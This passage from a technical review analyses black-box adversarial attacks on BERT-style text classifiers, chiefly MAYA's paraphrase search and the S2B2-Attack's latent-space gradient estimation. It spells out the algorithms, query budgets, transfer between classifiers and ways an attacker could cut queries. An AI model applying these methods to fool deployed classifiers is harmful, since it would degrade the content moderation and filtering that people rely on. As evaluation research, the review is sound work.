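| MNLI, BiLSTM | 87.1% (84) | 81.2% (34) | 72.3% (35) |
| MNLI, BERT | 91.7% (76) | 85.4% (27) | 76.0% (28) |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 89.6% (71) | 84.6% (27) | 77.6% (26) |
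| AG's News, BiLSTM | 91.3% (183) | 90.4% (46) | 82.9% (49) |
| AG's News, BERT | 93.1% (203) | 81.0% (42) | 80.6% (65) |
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 84.3% (226) | 77.4% (36) | 76.6% (46) |

In Chen and colleagues' results, MAYA beats every word-level attack except in two cases, both against the BiLSTM. BERT-Attack is slightly ahead on SST-2, and TextFooler ties with MAYA on MNLI. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that MAYA wins on all datasets and classifiers. Its margins over the best word-level attack are larger against BERT, at 8.5 points on SST-2, 7.0 on MNLI and 4.4 on AG's News.

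The agent uses 60% to 84% fewer queries than MAYA, but its success rate is up to 12 percentage points lower. The largest gap, on AG's News with BERT, arises mostly because the agent learned from a weaker version of MAYA. To save computation, that version paraphrased only by back-translation, and it succeeded on 82.6% of the texts. The agent came within two points of that rate with 42 queries instead of 249.

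The agent that uses probabilities succeeds more often than the label-only agent in eight of the nine comparisons. The difference in success rate ranges from −0.5 to +9.4 points and averages 4.4. It is 7 to 9 points on MNLI and close to zero for BERT and RoBERTa on AG's News. The label-only agent needs more queries in eight of the nine comparisons, and its texts have higher perplexity in all nine, though often only slightly.

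This comparison is cleaner than most in the literature because both versions use the same paraphrases and the same kind of agent. The label-only experiments capped queries at 15,000 per text, but the agent averaged only 22 to 65, so the cap can hardly have affected it. However, both versions treat a failed paraphrase the same way, so the gap between them reflects only how they choose words for blanks. Some of the gap may also come from the rule of keeping the least similar sentence, since a better rule for the label-only version might have narrowed it.

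The other label-only attacks in the comparison did worse or needed far more queries. SCPN's fixed templates fooled BERT on 52.7% of SST-2 examples. A genetic algorithm that swaps words reached 81.8% with about 7,500 queries per success, whereas the label-only agent reached 94.9% with 22. On MNLI, the genetic algorithm matched the agent's success rate but needed more than 6,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues also used the BERT-trained agents to attack sentiment models from two open-source software packages, which they had not trained themselves. The agent that used output probabilities succeeded on 93.9% of reviews against AllenNLP's model, and the label-only agent succeeded on 94.2% against Stanza's. These figures don't show which kind of feedback is better, because the agents attacked different models.

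Some of the texts also fool classifiers that weren't used to make them. Of the SST-2 texts that MAYA produced against BERT, 43.5% also fooled RoBERTa, compared with 29.2% for BERT-Attack. For the agent's texts, the rate was 52.9% when it used probabilities and 39.2% when it used labels. An attacker could therefore use one classifier's probabilities to prepare a blind attack on another.

### Whether the rewrites keep their meaning

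By automatic measures, MAYA's texts are more fluent than those of word-level attacks. Against BERT on SST-2, their average perplexity was 415, compared with 687 for BERT-Attack and 782 for TextFooler. They also had 4% fewer grammar errors than the originals, though partly because MAYA filters its paraphrases with the same grammar checker that Chen and colleagues used for the evaluation.

They also mixed 100 of MAYA's SST-2 texts with 100 original reviews and asked three people to judge the sentiment of each. The majority verdict matched the label for 88% of the originals and 84% of the adversarial texts. The originals averaged 4.24 on a five-point scale for naturalness, and the adversarial texts averaged 3.96.

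Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, got much worse results when they ran MAYA's released code on longer texts. Against BERT, MAYA succeeded on 97.0% of Yelp reviews and 94.2% of AG's News texts. But its word edits amounted to 43% of the text's length on Yelp and 64% on AG's News, compared with 11% and 29% for TextFooler. Raters found that only 53.5% of a sample of 100 successful Yelp attacks kept their original label.

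Lei and colleagues were comparing MAYA with their own attack, PLAT, so they had a reason to look for faults in MAYA. The longer texts also give MAYA more constituents to change, and Chen and colleagues discarded any SST-2 text with more than eight modifications, which probably kept their examples closer to the originals. The grammar results are harder to reconcile because both teams used LanguageTool on AG's News. Chen and colleagues found fewer errors in MAYA's rewrites than in the originals, while Lei and colleagues counted more than four new errors per text.

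Two examples from the paper show how the filters fail. In a negative review, the food's quality "has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA changed this to "has really last year was a big one for the fall". The paraphrasing system evidently rewrote the end of the sentence without seeing the beginning, and confused a decline with the season or something similar. In a positive review, MAYA changed "I love this place" to "I know this place". The antonym filter allows this because "know" is not an antonym of "love", but the opening is no longer praise.

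One of the examples that Chen and colleagues chose to illustrate MAYA's strengths changes the facts. MAYA rewrites a sports report so that a team due to be welcomed "to Allen Fieldhouse" is instead welcomed "to the semifinals". The text is still about sport, so the label is still correct, but the rewrite is not a paraphrase.

PLAT also selects the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class, but it generates candidates by removing a phrase and having a language model fill the gap using the surrounding text. A separate filter rejects phrases that are more typical of another class than of the correct one. PLAT succeeded slightly more often than MAYA on both datasets, and 77.1% of its Yelp texts kept their label. The two attacks use the classifier's probabilities in much the same way, so the improvement came from better candidates and a better filter.

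### Selection without guidance

Moraffah and Liu criticise MAYA for using probabilities only to choose among finished sentences. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the chosen sentence becomes the starting point for the next round, so the probabilities also affect which sentences the attack can reach later. In the worked example, MAYA would not have found its final rewrite if it had continued from a different candidate.

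Within a round, though, the paraphrasing systems receive no information about the classifier. Rewriting the verb phrase lowered the probability to 0.81 while rewriting the first clause barely changed it, but the systems can't use this to produce more rewrites that lower it. They would have returned the same paraphrases of the kept sentence if it had scored 0.51 instead of 0.81.

MAYA also keeps only one candidate per round. It drops a rewrite with a confidence of 0.83 in favour of one at 0.81, even if the first would have led to a misclassified paraphrase in the next round. When candidates are this close, small disturbances can change which one MAYA keeps, and *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that a randomised classifier can mislead MAYA in this way. Generating more paraphrases would give the attack more chances, but each one requires another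 query.

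## S2B2-Attack: how probabilities steer a search over sentences

MAYA's paraphrasing systems write their candidates without any information about the classifier. In the S2B2-Attack (Score-based Sentence-level BlackBox Attack), the classifier's probabilities also influence which sentences the attack generates next. The attack turns a sentence into a list of numbers, adds random noise to create several noisy lists, and turns these back into sentences for the classifier to label. It then shifts the centre of the noise towards the values that gave a lower loss and repeats the process. Moraffah and Liu report that the attack succeeded on 62% to 84% of the texts, depending on the dataset and classifier.

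### Turning sentences into numbers and back

The numbers come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a short list of numbers, called its latent vector, and the decoder generates a sentence from a latent vector.

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce its input. It may scatter its training sentences anywhere in the latent space, and a point between two of them may decode into nonsense. A VAE instead encodes each sentence as a cloud of points, and training pulls every cloud towards the same shape, normally a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. Write $q(z \mid x)$ for the cloud that the encoder assigns to sentence $x$, $p(x \mid z)$ for the probability that the decoder writes $x$ from the point $z$, and $p(z)$ for the standard Gaussian. Training maximises

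$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder can recover the sentence from its cloud. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the cloud differs from the standard Gaussian. This term makes the clouds overlap, so nearby points tend to decode into related sentences, and few decode into nonsense.

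Moraffah and Liu use a VAE called OPTIMUS, which Li, Gao and colleagues (*Optimus*, 2020) built from two existing language models, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. BERT summarises the sentence in 768 numbers, and a matrix converts these into the latent vector, which had 32 active dimensions in the paper's language-modelling tests. GPT-2 normally predicts each word only from the words before it, so OPTIMUS also gives it the latent vector. It adds a transformed copy of the vector to the representation of every word, and supplies another copy as extra input to each of GPT-2's 12 layers.

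GPT-2 can predict text well without the latent vector, so a decoder trained this way may learn to ignore it. An attacker's changes to the vector would then have no effect on the sentence. To prevent this, Li and colleagues switch off the divergence term for the first half of each training cycle, then gradually raise its weight. They also stop penalising a dimension once its divergence falls below a set minimum.

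One example illustrates the resulting space by moving in ten equal steps from one sentence's latent vector to another's. The first sentence is "children are looking for the water to be clear". After two steps the decoder outputs "children are looking at the water", and after six, "the people are playing soccer in the field". Every sentence on the way is grammatical, but by the third step the text no longer mentions water. The last two points decode into the same sentence, so a small movement can leave the text unchanged.

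Li and colleagues trained OPTIMUS on Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens (words or word fragments), and they acknowledge that it can control only sentences of moderate length. Moraffah and Liu also use it on Yelp reviews, which average about 150 words, so a single latent vector has to encode much more text than in OPTIMUS's original training.

### Searching over distributions of rewrites

The S2B2-Attack searches for a good distribution of rewrites. It draws a perturbation $\delta$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension, and adds it to the original sentence's latent vector $z_0$. A decoder $D$ then turns $z_0 + \delta$ into a candidate sentence. When $\mu$ is zero, the candidates scatter around the original sentence. A nonzero $\mu$ centres them on a different point, and the attacker can change $\mu$ by arbitrarily small amounts.

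The attack looks for the $\mu$ that gives the lowest average loss:

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(D(z_0 + \delta))\big]$$

where $L$ is the margin loss for now. Averaging makes the search possible even though text changes in jumps. If the decoder always picks the most probable next word, a tiny change to the latent vector usually produces the same sentence and therefore exactly the same loss. The average changes smoothly, because moving $\mu$ gradually changes how often each sentence turns up among the samples.

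So $\sigma$ can't be too small. If all the samples decode into the same sentence, they have the same loss, and the attacker learns nothing about where to move.

### Estimating the gradient from losses alone

The attacker can't differentiate $J$ directly because the classifier's parameters are hidden. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, describe a family of methods that estimate the gradient using only the loss of each sample. Write $\pi(\delta \mid \mu)$ for the Gaussian density and $L(\delta)$ for the loss of the sentence decoded from $z_0 + \delta$. Then

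$$\nabla_\mu J = \int L(\delta)\, \nabla_\mu \pi(\delta \mid \mu)\, d\delta = \int L(\delta)\, \pi(\delta \mid \mu)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi(\delta \mid \mu)\, d\delta$$

The second step holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function. The last integral is again an average over the Gaussian, so samples can approximate it. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the Gaussian density is $-\|\delta - \mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $(\delta - \mu)/\sigma^2$. With $p$ samples $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_p$, this gives

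$$\nabla_\mu J \approx \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} L(\delta_i)\, \frac{\delta_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

This formula uses only the value of the loss, so the attacker needs no gradient from the classifier or the decoder. The attacker then updates the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu - \eta \nabla_\mu J$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

Moraffah and Liu write the gradient using the log-probability of the rewritten sentence instead of the Gaussian log-probability. The sentence's probability would be hard to calculate, because many perturbations can lead to the same sentence. Using the Gaussian log-probability gives the same average gradient and requires only the samples and their losses.

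### One step worked by hand

Suppose the latent space has one dimension, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the attack draws four samples. The losses are invented.

| Sample $\delta$ | Margin loss | Loss times $(\delta - \mu)/\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 2.9 | −3.48 |
| −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.72 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.32 |

The last column averages −0.52, which is the estimated gradient. The update subtracts this gradient times the learning rate of 0.01, so the mean moves from 0 to 0.0052, toward lower losses. None of the four rewrites changed the label, but the attack could still use their probabilities to choose a direction.

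With label feedback, the natural loss is 1 for a correctly classified rewrite and 0 for a misclassified one. All four losses are then 1, so the last column contains the samples themselves. The gradient is their average, which is 0, so the mean doesn't move.

This average is zero only because the four samples happen to cancel out. If another four averaged 0.3, the estimated gradient would be 0.3 and the mean would move slightly to the left, even though the labels contain no information about direction. Over many draws, these random steps tend to cancel out. The labels provide a direction once a sample is misclassified, but by then the attacker already has a successful rewrite.

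Probability feedback has the same kind of noise. If every loss is close to 3, the estimate contains roughly three times whatever the samples happen to average, which can hide the small differences between the losses.

### The same method in attacks on images

Ilyas and colleagues used this gradient estimate in the image attack described earlier. They tested each noise pattern together with its opposite, so any constant shared by all the losses cancels exactly. In an intermediate test, where the classifier returned only the top class and its probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624, which was still about 54 times fewer than with labels alone.

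The S2B2-Attack is even closer to the image attack in *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues use the estimated gradient to change one image step by step, whereas NATTACK learns the mean of a Gaussian whose samples are likely to fool the classifier. Both NATTACK and the S2B2-Attack minimise the same margin loss and update the mean in almost the same way. NATTACK converts each sample into an image, while the S2B2-Attack decodes each sample into a sentence.

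NATTACK also standardises the losses before each update by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the part that all the losses share and stops their scale from affecting the step size. When Li and colleagues added NATTACK's features one at a time to Ilyas and colleagues' attack, standardising the losses raised its success rate against one defended image classifier from 83.3% to 90.9%. Wierstra and colleagues go further and use only the ranking of the samples. The published S2B2 algorithm uses the raw losses and doesn't pair its samples, so its gradient estimates are noisier than they need to be.

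The image attacks also limit how far any pixel may change, which in practice keeps the true label the same. A limit on the latent vector would not guarantee this, since a small change to the vector can replace water with a crowd of people in the decoded sentence. The S2B2-Attack therefore measures how similar the decoded sentence is to the original and adds a penalty to the loss.

### Penalising changes in meaning

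The penalty uses BERTScore, a similarity measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced to evaluate machine translations and image captions. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, unlike the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents each sentence with a single embedding. Each token's embedding depends on its context, so "bank" has different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank loan".

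The version in the S2B2-Attack matches every token of the original with the most similar token of the rewrite. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of the tokens in the original $x$ and the rewrite $x'$, scaled to length 1, the score is

$$R(x, x') = \sum_{i} w_i \max_{j}\, u_i \cdot v_j$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rarer tokens. This scoring has two weaknesses for an attack on sentiment. A common word such as "not" gets a low weight, so dropping it may lower the score only slightly. The score also measures only whether the original's content has a counterpart in the rewrite, not whether the rewrite adds anything. Zhang and colleagues define a second score that checks the rewrite's content against the original and would penalise additions, but the S2B2-Attack doesn't use it.

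The full loss is

$$L'(x') = L(x') + \lambda\,\big(1 - R(x, x')\big)$$

where $L(x')$ is the margin loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Moraffah and Liu choose it for their experiments from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The search works as before, with $L'$ in place of $L$.

BERTScore can in theory range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observe that its scores fall in a much narrower range, so they offer a rescaled version in which random sentence pairs score about 0. Moraffah and Liu's formula uses the unscaled score, which makes the penalty weaker than it looks.

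Suppose, for example, that unrelated sentences score 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 1. The two rewrites of the film review in the first section had margin losses of 2.59 and 0.20. Even if the first were a perfect paraphrase and the second had nothing to do with the film, their total losses would be 2.59 and 0.40, and the attack would choose the second. With these numbers, the penalty mainly affects the choice between rewrites whose margin losses differ by less than 0.2.

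It also matters once the label has changed, because the margin term is then zero and the search optimises only similarity, favouring the rewrites closest to the original. As the rewrites get closer, some return to the correct label and the margin term becomes nonzero again. If the search ran for long enough, the mean would probably settle where the two terms balance, near where the label changes.

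Moraffah and Liu describe their sample rewrites as misclassified with high probability, although the loss doesn't reward confident misclassification and they list it among the goals they did not explore. If the classifier is confident in these errors, the random spread of the samples is a more likely cause than the movement of the mean.

### The algorithm and what it requires

The complete attack on one text runs as follows:

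1. Choose a starting value for the mean $\mu$, for example zero in every dimension.
2. Encode the original text to get its latent vector $z_0$.
3. Draw 20 perturbations from the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1.
4. Add each perturbation to $z_0$.
5. Decode the 20 results into candidate texts.
6. Send the candidates to the classifier, and calculate the loss $L'$ of each from the returned probabilities and its BERTScore.
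7. Estimate the gradient from the 20 losses and perturbations.
8. Move $\mu$ against the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.01.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 until there have been 50 rounds, then return $\mu$.

The attacker can then draw adversarial texts from the learned distribution. Twenty samples in each of 50 rounds make 1,000 queries, which Moraffah and Liu give as the maximum per text. The printed algorithm has no rule for stopping early, even if the first round contains a misclassified rewrite. The 1,000 queries also exclude any needed to check the texts drawn at the end. An attacker could avoid the unnecessary rounds and the final checks by stopping at the first misclassified candidate that is similar enough to the original.

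A variance of 1 is large for this latent space. If sentences' latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian, as the VAE's training encourages, the difference between the vectors of two unrelated sentences has a variance of 2 in each dimension. Typical distances grow with the square root of the variance, so with $\mu = 0$ a perturbation moves a sentence's latent vector about 70% as far as the distance between two unrelated sentences.

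The published samples are much closer to their originals than this suggests. In one, a report that Britain's riders "slip down to third" now says they "drop to third place", and the classifier moves it from sports to world news. The encoder may spread texts more widely than the standard Gaussian, which would make the perturbations relatively smaller, or Moraffah and Liu may have picked unusually close rewrites. They don't report how accurately the decoder reproduces an unperturbed text, which would show how much of the rewording comes from OPTIMUS itself.

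Besides the classifier's probabilities, the attack also needs text for fine-tuning OPTIMUS. Moraffah and Liu fine-tune it for one pass through each benchmark's training set and attack texts from the separate test sets. They list this fine-tuning requirement as a limitation. The fine-tuning doesn't use labels, so an attacker without the original data could try similar public reviews or news articles, though Moraffah and Liu did not test this. They also state that the attack does not work on classifiers built from generative models such as GPT and T5.

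### Steering or repeated sampling

With these settings, the mean can move only a short way. In the worked example, it moved by 0.0052 in one round. If the gradient stayed the same for all 50 rounds, the mean would end up 0.26 from its starting point, about a quarter of the samples' standard deviation. Random samples land much further away. In any given direction, the furthest of 20 typically lies about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, and the furthest of 1,000 about 3.2.

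Relative to their sampling noise, the image attacks take much larger steps than the S2B2-Attack. Ilyas and colleagues sample with a standard deviation of 0.001 and change each pixel by 0.01 per step, ten times the standard deviation. NATTACK uses a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.008. With the worked example's losses and its four samples scaled to that standard deviation, NATTACK would move its mean by about 0.67 standard deviations in one step, roughly 130 times as far as the S2B2-Attack does.

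A small shift in the mean can still help when success depends on rare samples. Suppose the film review's margin loss starts at 3.48 and falls linearly along the best direction in the latent space. A steeper fall moves the mean further and makes it easier for a random sample to reach a loss of zero. The table, which leaves out the similarity penalty, gives the chance that at least one of the 1,000 samples is misclassified, first with the mean fixed at zero and then with the mean following the exact gradient.

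| Fall in loss per unit of distance | Mean's final position | Chance of success with a fixed mean | Chance of success with a moving mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 22% | 49% |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 93% | over 99% |

In the middle row, steering more than doubles the chance of success. In the other two rows, sampling alone largely determines the outcome. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of steering, because it assumes the best direction stays the same for all 50 rounds. In a real latent space, the best direction is likely to change as the sentence does, and the similarity penalty may pull the mean back towards the original.

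Raising the learning rate would move the mean further but also magnify the noise. With 20 samples and losses near 3.48, chance alone gives each coordinate of the estimated gradient a standard deviation of about 0.78. At a learning rate of 1, the mean would move randomly by nearly that much in every dimension each round. Standardising the losses or pairing the samples would reduce this noise and make larger steps safer.

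With steps this small, running 50 rounds is almost the same as drawing 1,000 samples from a single distribution. Wierstra and colleagues consider this wasteful and propose reusing most of the old samples after each small update. If the S2B2-Attack replaced only a tenth of its samples per round, the smallest share Wierstra and colleagues use, it would need about 120 queries. But the estimates used to update the mean would be noisier, and the attacker would have nearly 900 fewer chances to find a misclassified rewrite by luck.

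If those chances account for most of the attack's success, probabilities add little to this search, and an attacker who keeps the mean at zero and checks only the labels of the decoded samples should do almost as well.

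## S2B2-Attack: what its experiments show about probability feedback

A researcher could test whether steering adds much to repeated sampling by running both on the same generator with the same number of queries. Moraffah and Liu came close to this in one part of their comparison of six attacks. They attacked classifiers built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using texts from AG's News, Yelp reviews and long IMDB film reviews. Both sets of reviews were labelled positive or negative.

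SCPN and SynPG use no feedback, and the GAN search uses only labels. MAYA-score and MAYA-decision are versions of MAYA that paraphrase but don't replace single words. MAYA-score picks the paraphrase with the lowest probability for the correct class, while MAYA-decision checks only whether the label has changed. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT, with the average Universal Sentence Encoder similarity between rewrite and original in parentheses.

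| Attack | Feedback | AG's News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | Probabilities | 81.2% (0.72) | 62.2% (0.65) | 66.9% (0.71) |
| MAYA-score | Probabilities | 75.2% (0.56) | 54.7% (0.46) | 52.8% (0.48) |
| MAYA-decision | Labels | 71.3% (0.54) | 49.8% (0.46) | 48.9% (0.48) |
| GAN search | Labels | 70.2% (0.62) | 44.6% (0.51) | 38.6% (0.48) |
| SCPN | None | 63.4% (0.58) | 38.2% (0.44) | 48.2% (0.45) |
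| SynPG | None | 66.8% (0.51) | 35.1% (0.39) | 45.1% (0.39) |

S2B2-Attack's success rates against RoBERTa and XLNet are within three points of its rates against BERT. The attack has the highest success rate and similarity on every dataset and classifier.

Moraffah and Liu also say that the label-only attacks outperform the blind ones. This is true on AG's News and IMDB, but on Yelp the GAN search does worse than both SCPN and SynPG against all three classifiers. A poor generator can evidently cancel the advantage of seeing labels, so comparing attacks with different generators gives little evidence about the effect of feedback.

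### MAYA with and without probabilities

MAYA-score succeeded more often than MAYA-decision on every dataset and classifier, by 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points and by 5.1 on average. The two attacks' rewrites were about equally similar to the originals, so MAYA-score's extra successes did not come from changing the meaning more. The gain is close to the 4.4-point difference between the two versions of the agent in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

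The source of the gain is less clear. With two classes and a fixed set of paraphrases, probabilities can't raise the success rate. If any paraphrase is misclassified, so is the one with the lowest probability for the correct class, and an attacker who checks every label will also find a success. On IMDB and Yelp, MAYA-score can therefore do better only by continuing from its best failed rewrite, as the original MAYA does, or by testing more rewrites. Moraffah and Liu don't report how many rewrites either version tested.

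They also don't explain exactly what MAYA-decision is. They describe MAYA-score as an extension of MAYA to probability feedback, but MAYA already used probabilities. Chen and colleagues' own label-only attack is an agent they trained to imitate MAYA. The agent needs the victim's probabilities only to choose words for blanks, so without word replacements it would make the same choices with labels as with probabilities.

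If MAYA-decision is this agent, the 5.1 points measure the difference between MAYA's full search and an imitation of it that makes fewer queries. Chen and colleagues found differences of up to 12 points between the two even when the agent received probabilities. If MAYA-decision is a plain search that checks labels, the comparison fairly tests the effect of probability feedback, provided both versions tested similar numbers of rewrites.

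### The reported improvement of about 15%

Moraffah and Liu conclude that the S2B2-Attack improves on the best label-only attack by about 15%, and that this gain justifies using probabilities. MAYA-decision is the best label-only attack in all nine comparisons. The S2B2-Attack's success rate is 9.9 to 18.0 percentage points higher, 14.2 on average, so the 15% is presumably a rounded average in percentage points. As a relative increase in the success rate, the average would be about 27%.

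Most of this lead comes from the gap between two attacks that both use probabilities. On average, MAYA-score is 5.1 points ahead of MAYA-decision, and the S2B2-Attack is 9.1 points ahead of MAYA-score. The S2B2-Attack may gain some of those 9.1 points by using the probabilities better, but it also has a different generator and a penalty for changes in meaning.

S2B2-Attack also had an advantage in its generator, OPTIMUS, which Moraffah and Liu fine-tuned on the training texts of each dataset. They ran SCPN and the GAN search with ready-made weights from OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit. A model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews will probably write more convincing Yelp reviews than one that wasn't.

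Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) avoided this kind of unequal comparison between word-level attacks in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. They ran their own search method separately with each competitor's synonyms and checks.

*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. In one of its experiments, a simple combination of existing methods needed far fewer queries than a published attack with the same access. To measure the value of probabilities, a study has to compare attackers with different knowledge, but it can keep everything else the same. For S2B2-Attack, the simple baseline is to sample repeatedly from OPTIMUS and check the classifier's label for each sample.

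### Four searches with the same generator

Moraffah and Liu come closest to this comparison in their ablation study, where they replace one part of the attack at a time. They kept OPTIMUS as the generator and varied the search. The table gives the success rates against BERT, with similarity in parentheses.

| Search | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 69.1% (0.66) | 40.1% (0.50) |
| Check labels | 75.4% (0.67) | 45.9% (0.55) |
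| Pick the rewrite with the lowest probability for the correct class | 77.3% (0.68) | 52.3% (0.56) |
| Move the mean using all the losses (S2B2-Attack) | 81.2% (0.72) | 62.2% (0.65) |

With the same generator, the S2B2-Attack beats the label-only search by 5.8 points on AG's News and 16.3 on IMDB. Picking the best rewrite accounts for 1.9 and 6.4 of those points, respectively, and moving the mean accounts for the rest. On AG's News, checking labels adds 6.3 points to the blind attack, slightly more than the 5.8 that probabilities add to the label-only search.

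The table also shows that OPTIMUS is not always the better generator. With labels only, its success rate is 4.1 points higher than MAYA-decision's on AG's News but 3.9 points lower on IMDB. If the two label-only searches had similar numbers of attempts, the S2B2-Attack's lead on IMDB must therefore come from its search.

The number of attempts could matter more than the type of feedback. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the rewrites close to a certain review. An attacker who tests 20 rewrites has an 18% chance of finding a mislabeled one, while one who tests 1,000 is almost certain to. The S2B2-Attack can test 1,000 rewrites per text, but Moraffah and Liu don't give the number for the other three searches.

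The success rates suggest that the numbers of attempts per text differed or were small. Moraffah and Liu say only that the blind attack involves no search. If it submits a single random rewrite per text, 69.1% of first attempts succeed on AG's News. A second attempt that succeeded on a quarter of the remaining texts would raise this to 76.8%, above the 75.4% reported for the label-only search.

Another possible explanation is that the blind attack is already counted as successful if any of many rewrites works, as in SCPN's evaluation. Or most of the remaining texts may have no misclassified rewrites near them, so further attempts would fail too. But the S2B2-Attack takes small steps, so it searches almost the same region as a label-only search would, and it still succeeds on 81.2% of the texts. A label-only search with 1,000 attempts might therefore do much better than 75.4%.

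### Results that don't fit together

Moraffah and Liu write that they left the similarity penalty out of every attack in the ablation study to make the comparison fair. But the S2B2-Attack's success and similarity results in that study exactly match those in the main experiment, which used the penalty. Another of their tests shows that changing the penalty's weight changes both results.

They probably reused the main results. If so, S2B2-Attack was the only one of the four searches that used the penalty, which lowers the success rate. Moving the mean would then raise the success rate by more than the table suggests. The penalty would also account for some of S2B2-Attack's higher similarity, which would explain why similarity on IMDB rises from 0.56 to 0.65 in the last row but barely changes in the row above.

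The ablation also includes a paraphrase generator that Moraffah and Liu say is MAYA's. Its results without feedback are identical to SCPN's in the main experiment, and those with probabilities are identical to MAYA-score's. SCPN and MAYA use different paraphrase models, so the generator isn't the same in both rows.

The label-only result should match MAYA-decision's result in the main experiment, but it is lower, at 68.1% rather than 71.3% on AG's News and 42.9% rather than 49.8% on IMDB. The apparent value of probabilities depends considerably on which result is used as the baseline.

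| Baseline for MAYA-score | Gain on AG's News | Gain on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| MAYA-decision in the main experiment | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Label-only paraphrase search in the ablation | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |

Moraffah and Liu report results for the first three searches with the GAN generator, but mark the S2B2-Attack's search as not applicable because they consider the GAN's space discrete. That space is continuous, so they could have run the search there and shown whether the gain from moving the mean depends on OPTIMUS.

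On IMDB, picking the rewrite with the lowest probability raised the GAN's success rate from 44.6% to 57.4%. That would put it ahead of OPTIMUS, which reached 52.3% with the same search. However, the paper prints the 57.4% figure as "0.57.4", so that number may contain another error.

### How large the random error could be

Moraffah and Liu report neither error bars nor the number of texts they attacked. If they attacked 1,000 per dataset, as is common in this literature, two equally good attacks with independent results could easily differ by about four points by chance. With 200 texts, they could differ by about nine. Running both attacks on the same texts usually makes the comparison more precise. MAYA-score's lead in all nine comparisons is unlikely to be pure luck, although the comparisons are not independent because they come from three datasets.

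Differences in set-up can have larger effects. Chen and colleagues attacked AG's News classifiers with SCPN and succeeded on 52.5% of the texts against BERT and 57.5% against RoBERTa. Moraffah and Liu report 63.4% and 67.4% for the same attack. The two teams trained their own classifiers and probably attacked different texts. The gap of about ten points between their results is twice the average gain from MAYA-decision to MAYA-score.

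### Similarity, grammar and fluency

Moraffah and Liu varied the weight of the similarity penalty from 0 to 2 in attacks on RoBERTa. As the weight rose, the rewrites became more similar to the originals and the success rate fell. They consider weights of 0.5 and 1 the best compromise, but don't state whether they chose them on separate texts. If they used the texts they later attacked, the results slightly overstate how well S2B2-Attack works.

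The S2B2-Attack experiments measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder because the attack already optimises BERTScore, so reporting BERTScore would have favoured it. The fluency measure is less independent of the attack. It is perplexity computed with GPT-2, and the attack's decoder is a fine-tuned GPT-2, so the attack should tend to produce text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability.

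The table shows results against BERT, and lower is better in every column. Moraffah and Liu call the grammar figure an increase rate relative to the original texts, but do not state whether 1.45 means 1.45% or 145% more errors.

| Attack | IMDB, grammar errors | IMDB, perplexity | Yelp, grammar errors | Yelp, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | 1.45 | 99 | 1.67 | 110 |
| MAYA-score | 1.90 | 116 | 2.17 | 162 |
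| MAYA-decision | 1.83 | 122 | 2.29 | 171 |
| GAN search | 2.98 | 137 | 3.22 | 175 |
| SCPN | 3.93 | 165 | 3.86 | 186 |
| SynPG | 4.61 | 238 | 4.91 | 265 |

The two MAYA variants score about the same, so probabilities seem to have little effect on fluency by themselves. S2B2-Attack's better scores probably come from its generator.

No people rated the rewrites, so nobody knows how many kept their original label. The published examples suggest that this share may depend on the dataset. In one Yelp review, the quality of the chicken wings changes from "bad" to "mediocre", but the wings are still overpriced, tough and greasy. The classifier now predicts positive, though few people would read the review that way.

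The topics in AG's News are harder to judge. One article describes women grilling fish in rowboats on Bangkok's canals, which urban sprawl is replacing. The dataset labels it science and technology, and the classifier assigns the rewrite to business. Many readers might choose world news for both versions. Human raters would need to label the originals as well as the rewrites, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study, to separate the attack's errors from doubtful labels in the dataset.

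### Whether 1,000 queries is a normal number

Moraffah and Liu argue that their maximum of 1,000 queries per text is similar to what word-level attacks need. Citing Maheshwary and colleagues, they write that TextFooler takes 1,130.4 and 750 queries on average to attack BERT on IMDB. The first number is TextFooler's, but the second is for the attack that Maheshwary and colleagues proposed as an alternative needing fewer queries. That attack ranks words partly with a separate model, which doesn't require querying the victim classifier.

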